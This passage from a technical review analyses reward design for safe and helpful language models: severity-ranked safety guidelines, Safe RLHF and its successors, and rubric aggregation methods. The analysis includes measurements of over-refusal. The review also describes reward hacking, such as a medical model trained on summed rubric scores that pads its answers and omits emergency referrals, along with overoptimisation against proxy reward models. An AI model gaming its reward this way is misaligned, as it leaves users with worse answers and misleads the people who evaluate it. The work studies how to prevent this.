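4. A classifier applies the guidelines to real conversations. A pair survives only if the stricter guideline flags nearly everything that the laxer one flags.

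"Nearly everything" means that the lower confidence bound on the share must exceed 95%, which takes at least 59 flagged conversations even if the stricter guideline misses none. A guideline would also pass this test against a copy of itself, so passing shows only that a guideline is at least as strict as the other. Two of the researchers checked 100 surviving pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85%.

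The reward is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers "safe" rather than "unsafe". For a response $y$ under a lenient policy and a strict one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y, p_{\text{lenient}}) - r(x, y, p_{\text{strict}}) - m\big)$$

The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would train the reverse of what it describes. The margin $m$ worsened results in a test on a smaller model, and Jiang and colleagues set it to zero because their pairs show the order of two items but not how far apart they are.

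They also trained the model on ordinary safety labels and on invented categories, which can turn a safe response into an unsafe one. The table shows how often each model picked the safer member of a pair:

| Model | Pairs built from BeaverTails | Pairs built from WildGuardMix | Human-labeled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 65.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5% | 59.8% | 64.2% |
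| Without severity pairs or invented categories | 58.3% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| With severity pairs only | 76.2% | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| Full model | 78.2% | 64.8% | 76.3% |

The severity pairs account for almost all of the improvement. But the same four-step process produced both the training pairs and the test pairs in the first two columns, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to pairs built in another way. Even on these test pairs, the full model gets about a fifth of one set and a third of the other wrong, though some of the intended answers may be wrong.

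The pairs also leave something out. Suppose the lenient policy bans torture scenes and the strict one bans fist fights as well. These invented scores are positive when the response is allowed:

| | Lenient policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fist fight | 2 | −3 |
| Torture scene | −1 | −2 |

The scores in both rows fall as the policy gets stricter, and all have the right sign, but under the strict policy the torture scene scores higher than the fist fight. Pairs that keep the response fixed cannot rule this out, because reward can fall as strictness rises without falling as harm rises. The last column of the first table is therefore the most informative, since its pairs compare two different responses. Adding the severity pairs raised accuracy in that column by about ten points, but the column's pairs come from a dataset that the model also saw in training, so this does not test the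 model on unfamiliar material.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

That dataset belongs to an older design. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked annotators two separate questions about each pair of responses, which is more helpful and which is more harmful, and trained a separate model on each set of answers. The reward model $r$ scores helpfulness and the cost model $c$ scores harm. The policy then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost within a limit $\tau$:

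$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

A limit needs a zero point, which comparisons alone cannot supply. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model's zero point comes from safety labels, each treated as a comparison with a reference response, so a cost above zero means "unsafe".

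In practice the policy trains on $r - \lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while the average cost is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. The combined score never rises with cost, so it is monotone, but if $\lambda$ reaches zero, harm no longer affects it. As with any limit on average harm, safe answers can offset dangerous ones.

Later work mostly changes how the limit is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that *Safe RLHF* does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

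In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider the whole distribution of costs instead of only the average. They want the new policy's costs to be stochastically lower than the original model's, meaning lower or equal at every point from the best outcomes to the worst. Their constraint is weaker than this goal because it requires the total of the improvements to reach a threshold but does not subtract deteriorations. Suppose four equally likely costs change from 0, 4, 8 and 12 to 0, 0, 0 and 20. The constraint records an average improvement of 3, although the worst cost has risen from 12 to 20. Some variants give more weight to improvements in the worst outcomes, but they still don't penalise deteriorations there.

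In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model rated 55% of answers safe before this stage of training, 93% after *Safe RLHF* and 88% to 97% after the seven variants of the new method. The same cost model had guided the training, so these ratings are weak evidence. GPT-4o-mini judged answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. Five of the seven variants beat *Safe RLHF* more often than they lost to it, but mostly by margins no larger than the variation between training runs. The reward model rated three of those five less helpful than *Safe RLHF*.

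### Do reward models represent degrees of harm?

An ordinary reward model does not score harm separately, but it may still contain information about how harmful a response is. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by freezing each reward model and training a simple classifier to predict the harm level from the features the model uses to compute its score. The easy version of the test has two classes, harmless and harmful. The hard version separates minor harm from anything worse.

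Of the models Huo and colleagues highlight, the best was a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 90.9% on the easy version and 87.3% on the hard one. Another reward model built on the same Llama model scored 86.5% and 81.7%. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct baseline scored 80.4% and 75.6%, so the underlying language model probably supplies much of this information. Two other reward models both scored 54.5% on the easy version, which suggests that their probes gave every response the same label.

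Some reward models therefore represent grades of harm internally, but a probe cannot show that the score uses them. If a model has one feature for helpfulness and one for harm, and its score gives the harm feature zero weight, a probe will read harm perfectly even though harm does not affect the score. The hard version also merges the two worst levels in the original data, so it does not test whether a model can tell serious harm from grave harm.

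### Does refusing everything win?

The main objection to penalising harm is that a policy can refuse every request and count as harmless by most measures, while being of no use. *Safe RLHF* raised this objection early on. Monotonicity does not itself favour refusal, because it compares responses that differ only in harm, and a refusal usually differs from an answer in other ways too. Over-refusal comes from the weight a developer gives to harm, or from a harm score that treats harmless requests as dangerous.

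Jiang and colleagues measured the second problem with XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of prompts that test for needless refusals. They asked each safety model to classify an imaginary reply that simply agreed to the request. On OR-Bench, their model scored 0.831 on F1, which combines missed violations and false alarms. LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 0.784 and OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 0.469. This tests the judge. To test the policies that such judges produce, they trained a Mistral model under five safety policies, using the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score as the reward. One set of runs took the safety score from plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another took it from the configurable model:

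| Policy written for | Safety, Llama | Safety, configurable | Helpfulness, Llama | Helpfulness, configurable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab publisher | 0.92 | 0.77 | 3.80 | 4.75 |
| Film production | 0.87 | 0.81 | 3.49 | 4.93 |
| Game development | 0.87 | 0.80 | 3.59 | 4.72 |
| Language learning | 0.93 | 0.83 | 3.04 | 4.71 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.12 | 4.89 |

The configurable model made the policy more helpful and less safe in every setting. Jiang and colleagues prefer it because it scores higher on a measure that combines helpfulness and safety, and they regard the Llama runs as overly cautious. A developer who worried more about violations could conclude from the same table that the configurable model is worse.

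One reply to the objection is to give needless refusals a low score. Yuan and colleagues multiply a safety score $s$ by a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. A bare refusal scores low because $h$ is low, while one that gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative scores higher. In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of answers from a model trained this way as safe, against 87% for a model given refusal training. They found the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the second's in 30%.

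The remaining failures also became milder. On prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many other ways, but failures also became milder in the controlled pair. This suggests that grading the severity of a response can reduce both refusals and serious violations, which is difficult with a fixed line between answering and refusing.

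The other reply is to make strictness adjustable, so that a novelist and a bank can use different thresholds. Developers can adjust Jiang and colleagues' model by rewriting the policy. Under the full policy, the model flagged 84.3% of responses that broke a single rule. Explicitly permitting the content lowered that rate by 70.8 percentage points, while deleting the rule lowered it by only 12.5 points, so a developer who wants a laxer model has to permit the content explicitly.

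Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, adjust weights instead. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored items and used a weighted sum of 89 of them as the reward. Raising the weight on helpfulness made all three models they trained more helpful but also more harmful. Adjusting the weights therefore lets a developer control the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without removing the conflict between them.

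### When helpfulness outweighs a grave harm

A reward of helpfulness minus half of harm falls as harm rises, but it can still rank even the most harmful answer above a refusal. If both ratings run from 0 to 10, a fully helpful answer with a harm of 10 scores 5, while a harmless refusal with a helpfulness of 3 scores 3.

OpenAI's product $h \cdot s$ does better at the extreme, because a response with a safety score of zero gets zero reward. When the safety score is above zero, helpfulness can still compensate for harm. For example, a refusal with $h = 0.4$ and $s = 1$ gets a lower reward than a violation with $h = 1$ and $s$ above 0.4. OpenAI reserves middling safety scores for borderline and minor violations, so the protection against grave harm depends on the grader never scoring a grave violation as a minor one. Two violations with safety scores of zero also get the same reward, even if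 one is far worse.

Correcting the direction of the weights does not keep harm from rising. In Gaebler and colleagues' unconstrained fit for Gemma 3 12B, sycophancy had a positive weight although the constitution discourages it. They therefore fitted a second version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. Only two items, both about political argument, were left unconstrained. This makes the reward monotone in every constrained item. When they repeated their experiments with this version, the results were similar, and putting more weight on helpfulness still led to more harm.

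## Can criteria be scored separately and added up?

Gaebler and colleagues built their reward by adding up 89 separately scored items, and most training on rubrics works in a similar way. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether a response meets each item of a checklist ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$), and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, s_i(x,y)$$

Developers usually divide this by the total of the positive weights, so that a perfect response scores 1.

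The sum satisfies dominance if items that describe something good have positive weights and items that describe something bad have negative weights. The gap between two responses is $\sum_i w_i\,(s_i(y) - s_i(y'))$. If $y$ is at least as good as $y'$ on every item and better on one, no term is negative and at least one is positive. The standard formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) can weaken this property because it raises negative totals to zero, so removing one violation from a response that has several may not raise its score.

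The sum also assumes preferential independence for every group of items. Meeting an item adds the same amount whatever else the response does, so anything two responses have in common cancels out. Suppose a rubric gives 0.3 for citing evidence and 0.2 for admitting uncertainty, and one response does only the first while another does only the second. Many people would prefer the one that cites evidence if both have their facts right, but the one that admits uncertainty if both have their facts wrong. A sum has to rank the two responses the same way in both cases.

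### Easy items and essential ones

Suppose a rubric scores responses to someone who describes the symptoms of a heart attack. It gives 0.4 for the essential item, telling them to call an ambulance, and 0.2 each for three easy items, which are showing sympathy, explaining what the heart does and recommending rest. A response that meets only the easy items scores 0.6 and one that meets only the essential item scores 0.4, so adding the points ranks the response that fails to tell them to call an ambulance higher.

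A gate prevents this by setting the reward to zero whenever the essential item fails. The two responses then score 0 and 0.4. The gate violates strict dominance, because a response that meets the three easy items now ties with one that meets nothing. Multiplying the reward by 0.1 instead of zero restores dominance, because those two responses then score 0.06 and 0.

A heavier weight would also correct the ranking. With 0.55 on the essential item and 0.15 on each of the others, the two responses score 0.45 and 0.55. This sum ranks all 16 possible responses exactly as the 0.1 gate does, but the gaps between scores are different, and policy training uses the gaps. Suppose a policy can either attempt only the essential item, succeeding 30% of the time, or collect the three easy items every time:

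| Reward | Average for attempting the essential item | Average for collecting the easy items |
|---|---|---|
| Original sum | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Sum with a heavier essential weight | 0.165 | 0.45 |
| Original sum with the 0.1 gate | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The attempt is worthwhile only with the gate. A policy would not have to choose between the essential point and the extra material if it could include both, but the extra material can make the essential point hard to find.

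### What happened to medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward. It then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Coverage is the score on each question's own checklist, which resembles the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

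Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Appropriateness also fell from 62.5 to 29.5 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

The paper explains the drift with the formula for the average reward. If the policy meets item $i$ with probability $p_i$, the average (ignoring the floor at zero) is $\sum_i w_i p_i$ divided by the total positive weight. The gain from raising $p_i by one percentage point therefore depends on the item's weight but not on its difficulty. With equal weights, a correct decision about urgency adds as much reward as a reminder to drink water, which is very easy for the model to produce. This argument concerns what the reward favours, and the paper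 acknowledges that it does not prove what an optimiser will do.

The argument can be checked before training by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. The next table shows the average change in reward over 300 cases, on a 100-point scale. The last two columns show the results for the remedies described below.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same items in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
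| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criterion scores are added up, deleting the key recommendation changes the total no more than rewording the answer does, and naming one more item raises the total by more than the deletion lowers it.

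The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups that follow the steps of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group counts only if the response meets every item in it:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of items in group $k$, and $W_k$ is their total weight. For a penalty item, $s_i = 1$ means that the response avoids the fault. If meeting one item is independent of meeting the others, the reward a policy gains by improving on one item is proportional to the chance that it meets the rest of the group. With two other items in the group, that chance is 81% if the policy meets each of them 90% of the time, but 4% if it meets each 20% of the time. A language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. This clause names a fault,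 such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

The paper compared this with changes that left the sum in place:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical items weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
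| Sum, with a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same items, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but not much more appropriate. Tripling the weight of critical items didn't help either, perhaps because a few easy items can still make up for missing a critical one. The KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model. Grouping the items without rewording them recovered about a third of what was lost.

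These results are good evidence against adding up many small verdicts, but weaker evidence for all-or-nothing groups, because one overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit for each group. The table of edits also shows a weakness of grouping, since deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score very little, probably because many groups had already failed for other reasons and were earning no credit.

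Omissions in the rubrics caused some of the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier reported the same kind of reversal and blamed rubrics that omit important failures. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one item that checked whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking, appropriateness rose to 34.2 under the sum and 43.1 under ProRubric. Both aggregation and omission therefore seem to matter.

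The size of the fall also depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, recorded a fall of 28 points, while a judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a fall of 8. Two judges that were given no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided.

ProRubric did not restore appropriateness to the untrained model's level. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can still raise it, and answers averaged 9,800 characters. Plain supervised training on a set of high-scoring answers scored much higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, it lowered the model's scores on a medical exam and a graduate-level science test.

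Letting a strong score on one criterion offset a weak score on another is harmful in some domains and helpful in others. On a separate measure of appropriateness, training on a sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. A story with a weak opening may still be good if its ending is wonderful, but a sympathetic reply to a medical emergency is inadequate if it doesn't tell the person to call an ambulance.

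### Hard gates and soft ones

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a hard gate to train a model that answers questions about images. They label each rubric item essential or additional. The reward is zero if any essential item scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential items score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Their whole system raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data, compared with training that checked only the final answer. Those gains include the effects of better verification as well as the gate.

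Their gate can give a response zero even when it scores high on the essential items. Before applying the gate, they stretch each item's scores across the group of responses to a prompt, so that only the best score on an item can become 1. Suppose a response scores 0.94 on two essential items, and the best response scores 0.98 on both. After stretching, the first response falls short of 1 on both, so it gets zero.

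Gates also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a rubric has five essential items and the judge wrongly fails each one 10% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect response gets zero 41% of the time. This may be why hard gating did worse than a plain sum in Lv and colleagues' experiments. They compared GEAR, which reduces an item's credit when its prerequisites fail, with a hard gate built on the same prerequisites. For one model, the average over three benchmarks was 66.4 with the sum, 64.0 with the hard gate and 72.6 with GEAR. The pattern was almost the same for a second model.

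GEAR deliberately gives up preferential independence. For example, correct facts might be a strong prerequisite for citing evidence. If the facts are right, citing evidence earns 0.3, more than the 0.2 for admitting uncertainty. If they are wrong, GEAR keeps only 20% of the credit for evidence, or 0.06, so admitting uncertainty earns more, as it should.

The method can also break monotonicity when a penalty applies only in certain circumstances. Suppose giving medical advice adds 0.2 to the score, and omitting a warning about uncertainty subtracts 0.5, but only if the response gives advice. A response with neither advice nor a warning scores 0. Adding advice without a warning lowers the score to −0.3, although the response now meets one more desirable criterion and the verdicts on the others are unchanged. Most people would accept this violation, because a missing warning does no harm when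 there is no advice to qualify.

Much of GEAR's benefit is available without its formula. Lv and colleagues rewrote each item to state its own conditions, for example by giving credit for evidence only if the facts are correct, and then added up the items as usual. Averaged over both models, the score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. The rewritten items satisfy preferential independence better because each one already includes the facts it depends on. GEAR also cannot represent alternatives, such as two valid proofs when a response needs only one.

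### Bending the scores

Another approach keeps the sum but changes the scale of each score. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from the Inada conditions in economics, under which a good is extremely valuable when scarce and nearly worthless when abundant. With the settings they chose, a harmlessness score $s$ becomes

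$$f(s) = \begin{cases} \log(s+1) & \text{if } s > 0 \\ 2s & \text{if } s \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for both. Each pair of scores adds up to 1, but after the transformation the first response scores −1 and the second 0.91. In tests on a model with 2 billion parameters, an AI judge found the new policy's answers less harmful in 75% of the comparisons that were not ties, and about equally helpful.

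The transformed scores still form a sum of increasing functions, so dominance and preferential independence both hold. Compensation also remains possible, since raising the first response's helpfulness from 3 to 6 would put it ahead again. Below the threshold the penalty is linear, so it never becomes steep enough to rule out every trade. For pass-or-fail items, the transformation only changes the weight, because each item has just two values.

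The threshold also depends on the scores having a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. Adding a constant to every score can move responses across the bend in the curve and change their order after the transformation. Developers must therefore set the threshold using other evidence. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose theirs by testing several values.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

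An item's influence depends on more than its assigned weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an item's gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus the average for responses that do not. The item's effective weight is its assigned weight times this gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. An item with a gain one standard deviation above the average therefore counts about two and a half times as much as an item with the same assigned weight and a gain one standard deviation below.

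Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every item to the same gain, but this correction lowered the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain enlarges the noise in that item's scores.

They propose clipping the scores instead. For each group of responses, the method splits all the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster and takes the median of each. It then moves any score outside these two medians to the nearer one. This raised the share of correctly ranked groups to 77.2%. Models trained on clipped scores reached 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for models trained on raw scores.

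Clipping breaks strict dominance, since two responses above the upper limit on an item tie on that item. It can also make the order of two responses depend on which other responses are being scored. Suppose A scores 20 and −2 on two items and B scores 5 on both. With an upper limit of 20, A wins by 18 to 10, but if other responses pull that limit down to 8, B wins by 10 to 6. Fan and colleagues also define the correct order by the number of items met, so their ranking tests show how well a method recovers a sum, but not whether a sum is what people want.

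*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights using the judge's ratings. It reports that safety rules with more evenly spread ratings were worse at predicting which response people preferred. It therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the rule's ratings, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. On a benchmark of safety comparisons, a reward model with these weights picked the right response 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% with equal weights.

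Every weight is positive, so dominance and preferential independence hold, but compensation hardly changes. If ratings have five levels, no rule can weigh more than about 2.2 times as much as another. Entropy is also an imperfect guide to a rule's usefulness. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest possible weight, even though it cannot distinguish between responses.

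### Learning only from clear wins

Dominance alone can supply training pairs without any weights. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, start from a method that discards a response if it is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. The decision to discard a response therefore depends on the other responses in the group. Enlarging the group from 4 to 64 responses changed the decision for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three.

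Most discarded responses still dominated, or were dominated by, at least one other response in the group (88% with two rewards and 87% with three). GPDPO recovers these pairs and adds a loss that makes the dominating response more likely relative to the other. Whether one response dominates another depends only on those two, so other responses cannot reverse the pair. However, the main training loss still adds up the rewards, so a high score on one can still offset a low score on another.

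Dominance pairs are also scarce when a rubric is long. If 20 pass-or-fail items behaved like independent coin flips, one response would dominate the other in only about 0.6% of pairs. Real items are correlated, which makes such pairs more common, but dominance still can't rank pairs that involve a trade-off. Dominance pairs are also only as reliable as the attributes used to define them. One reward in Xu and colleagues' experiments rises with the length of the model's reasoning, up to 512 words, so of two equally correct answers, the one with longer reasoning can dominate.

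The next table compares how these methods combine item scores, taking those scores as given:

| Method | Dominance | Preferential independence | Can other responses reverse a pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, bent scores or ENCORE | Kept | Kept | No |
| Simple gate or ProRubric | Ties possible | Given up | No |
| GEAR | Can fail with conditional penalties | Given up | No |
| Clipping | Ties possible | Kept within a group | Yes |
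| GPDPO's extra pairs | Kept | Leaves trade-offs open | No |

### Scoring by distance to the best and the worst

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, give up the fixed scale altogether. Their method scores a group of responses to the same prompt as follows:

1. A judge compares every pair of responses on every item, which gives each response a win rate per item.
2. The method adjusts the rubric's weights, favouring items that separate the responses and do not duplicate other items.
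3. It divides each item's win rates by the square root of the sum of their squares, then multiplies them by the item's weight.
4. The highest value on each item defines an ideal response, and the lowest value defines a worst one. If $D^+$ and $D^-$ are a response's distances to these two points, its reward is

$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

This makes it harder for easy items to compensate for an essential one. In the earlier example, the essential item is worth 0.4 and the three easy items are worth 0.2 each. One response is better only on the essential item, and the other is better on all three easy items. Measured as a distance, the easy items together count for $\sqrt{3 \times 0.2^2} = 0.35$ instead of 0.6, so the essential item outweighs them. After the method adjusts the weights, the first response gets a reward of 0.59 and the second gets 0.41. Enough easy items would still reverse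 the order.

Dominance holds as long as every weight is positive. A response with win rates at least as high on every item, and higher on one, is closer to the ideal and further from the worst point. Yet adding a third response can reverse the order of two others. Take two items with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A beats B on the first, and B beats A on the second. Now add C, which loses to both on the first item and beats only A on the second:

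| Response | Win rates without C | Reward without C | Win rates with C | Reward with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 0.60 | 1 and 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.625 |
| C | – | – | 0 and 0.5 | 0.24 |

In this example, the adjustment in step 2 leaves the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 both times. With C present, step 3 puts B at (0.268, 0.358), the ideal at (0.537, 0.358) and the worst point at (0, 0). B is 0.268 from the ideal and 0.447 from the worst point, so it scores 0.625. B dominates C and scores higher, as it should, but adding C has moved B ahead of A even though neither A nor B has changed.

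The reversal comes from counting wins against whichever responses are in the group, as it did when green's presence put red ahead of blue under the Borda count. It doesn't depend on using distances, because a weighted average of the same win rates also reverses the order, giving A 0.6 and B 0.4 without C, and A 0.6 and B 0.7 with C. In training, the group is a random sample of the policy's own outputs, so the same two answers can swap places from one sample to the next. The method therefore doesn't give each response a single score, so preferences across groups are not guaranteed to be transitive.

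Despite this, Shen and colleagues report better results with their method. Their trained model averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, against 59.8 when they averaged the win rates instead of using distances. The average was 57.9 when they kept the distances but scored each response separately instead of comparing pairs. The same language model served as judge in training and in testing, which may inflate all of these figures. If the comparisons help, developers could compare each response with a fixed set of reference answers for its prompt. If the weights, scaling and ideal points were also fixed, adding a response like C could no longer change the order of A and B.

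## Do the constraints reduce reward hacking and errors on unfamiliar inputs?

To show that a constraint reduces reward hacking, experimenters have to train two policies with the same data, network and settings, one against the constrained score and one against the same score without the constraint. They then have to judge both by something not involved in training. The language model that judged Shen and colleagues' policies had played a part in training. No language model experiment described below meets all of these conditions. Gaebler and colleagues came close with their sign-constrained reward, but they studied the balance between helpfulness and harm, not reward hacking.

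### Overoptimisation curves

Human judgements are expensive, so researchers often use a larger reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. They train the policy to raise a different score, called the proxy, and plot both scores as optimisation increases. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the proxy.

The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. Researchers measure the pressure as a KL divergence from the original policy:

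$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0 for one response, 1.8 for 16 and 5.0 for 405. Best-of-$n$ can only choose among responses the original policy writes, while reinforcement learning can move the policy to responses the original would almost never have written, so ideally an experiment includes both.

The curves are only as reliable as the gold model. If the proxy and the gold model both give longer answers higher scores, both curves will rise as answers get longer, and the plot will show no hacking. The two sets of curves discussed below use the same gold model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons.

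### Why ranking accuracy is a weak substitute

Many studies report only ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which a reward model scores the preferred response higher. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why this is a poor guide to how a policy will turn out. Suppose a policy gives each response a weight and produces it with probability proportional to the exponential of that weight. If the responses share no features, training on the reward $r$ changes the weight of response $y$ at the rate

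$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. An error on a very unlikely response therefore hardly matters. An error that leaves a response below the average is usually harmless too, unless the response is one of the best.

Some errors even help. In this invented example, the policy can give three answers:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Rate of change | Rate if the mediocre answer scores 0 |
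|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2% | 1 | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 28% | 0.6 | +0.115 | −0.006 |
| Poor | 70% | 0 | −0.132 | −0.014 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre answer gains weight seven times as fast as the excellent one. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and nearly stops improving. Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer as zero, the policy in this example reaches the excellent answer several times sooner.

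That helpful error lowers ranking accuracy and also violates dominance if the mediocre answer is better than the poor one on some attribute and worse on none. So a reward model that obeys an axiom, or ranks more test pairs correctly, does not necessarily produce a better policy.

The theory covers one prompt and a simplified policy. In experiments with real language models, Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy for how much each error would harm training. The adjusted measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

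### A reward made of non-negative factors

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* describes the most direct attempt to use a sign constraint against reward hacking. Its model, BNRM, computes 1,024 factors $\theta_k$ from a prompt and response and combines them with weights $\Phi_k$ that are the same for every response:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0$$

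The model treats factors and weights as uncertain quantities, with prior distributions meant to keep most of them near zero. If this works, only a few factors will decide each score, and superficial ones, such as length, will get little weight.

The sign constraint allows every possible ranking of a finite set of responses. An unconstrained language model computes the factors, so a factor can measure the absence of harm as easily as its presence. A single factor with a weight of 1 could represent any reward that is never negative. Adding a large enough constant to every score makes the rewards for a finite set of responses non-negative without changing their ranking. Any benefit must therefore come from how the constraint affects learning.

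The next table compares BNRM with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and with InfoRM, a method that limits how much information the features can carry. HHH tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and RewardBench is a widely used test of reward models. Both differ from the training data, which for the Gemma models was 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback.

| Base model and test | Ordinary | InfoRM | BNRM |
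|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, HHH | 70.3% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 64.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HHH | 84.2% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench | 75.7% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Skywork 8B, RewardBench | 93.1% | not given | 93.6% |

BNRM is clearly more accurate than the ordinary model on unfamiliar inputs when the base model is small. On the older Gemma model, though, InfoRM achieves most of that improvement without BNRM's non-negative factors. On Skywork, which was already a strong reward model, BNRM adds only half a point.

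The results on length bias are similarly mixed. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, includes hard pairs in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. On these pairs, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 with the ordinary model to 0.123 with BNRM. A model that judged the pairs correctly would probably show a negative correlation, because the better responses are shorter. BNRM picked the right response in under 40% of the hard pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, so length and formatting still bias its scores, though less than they bias the ordinary model's.

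No experiment separates the effect of non-negativity from that of sparsity. The closest test varied how strongly training pulled the factors and weights towards their priors. At a tenth of the usual strength, RewardBench accuracy was 72.7%, close to the 72.5% in the main comparison, so the exact strength cannot explain much of the gain on this benchmark.

BNRM also used a learning rate five times the ordinary model's in the Gemma experiments and ten times in the Skywork experiment, which could account for some of its apparent advantages. For example, BNRM trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary model trained on 20,000. At the paper's batch size, two passes through 1,000 comparisons amount to only about 83 updates, too few for a model with a low learning rate to learn much.

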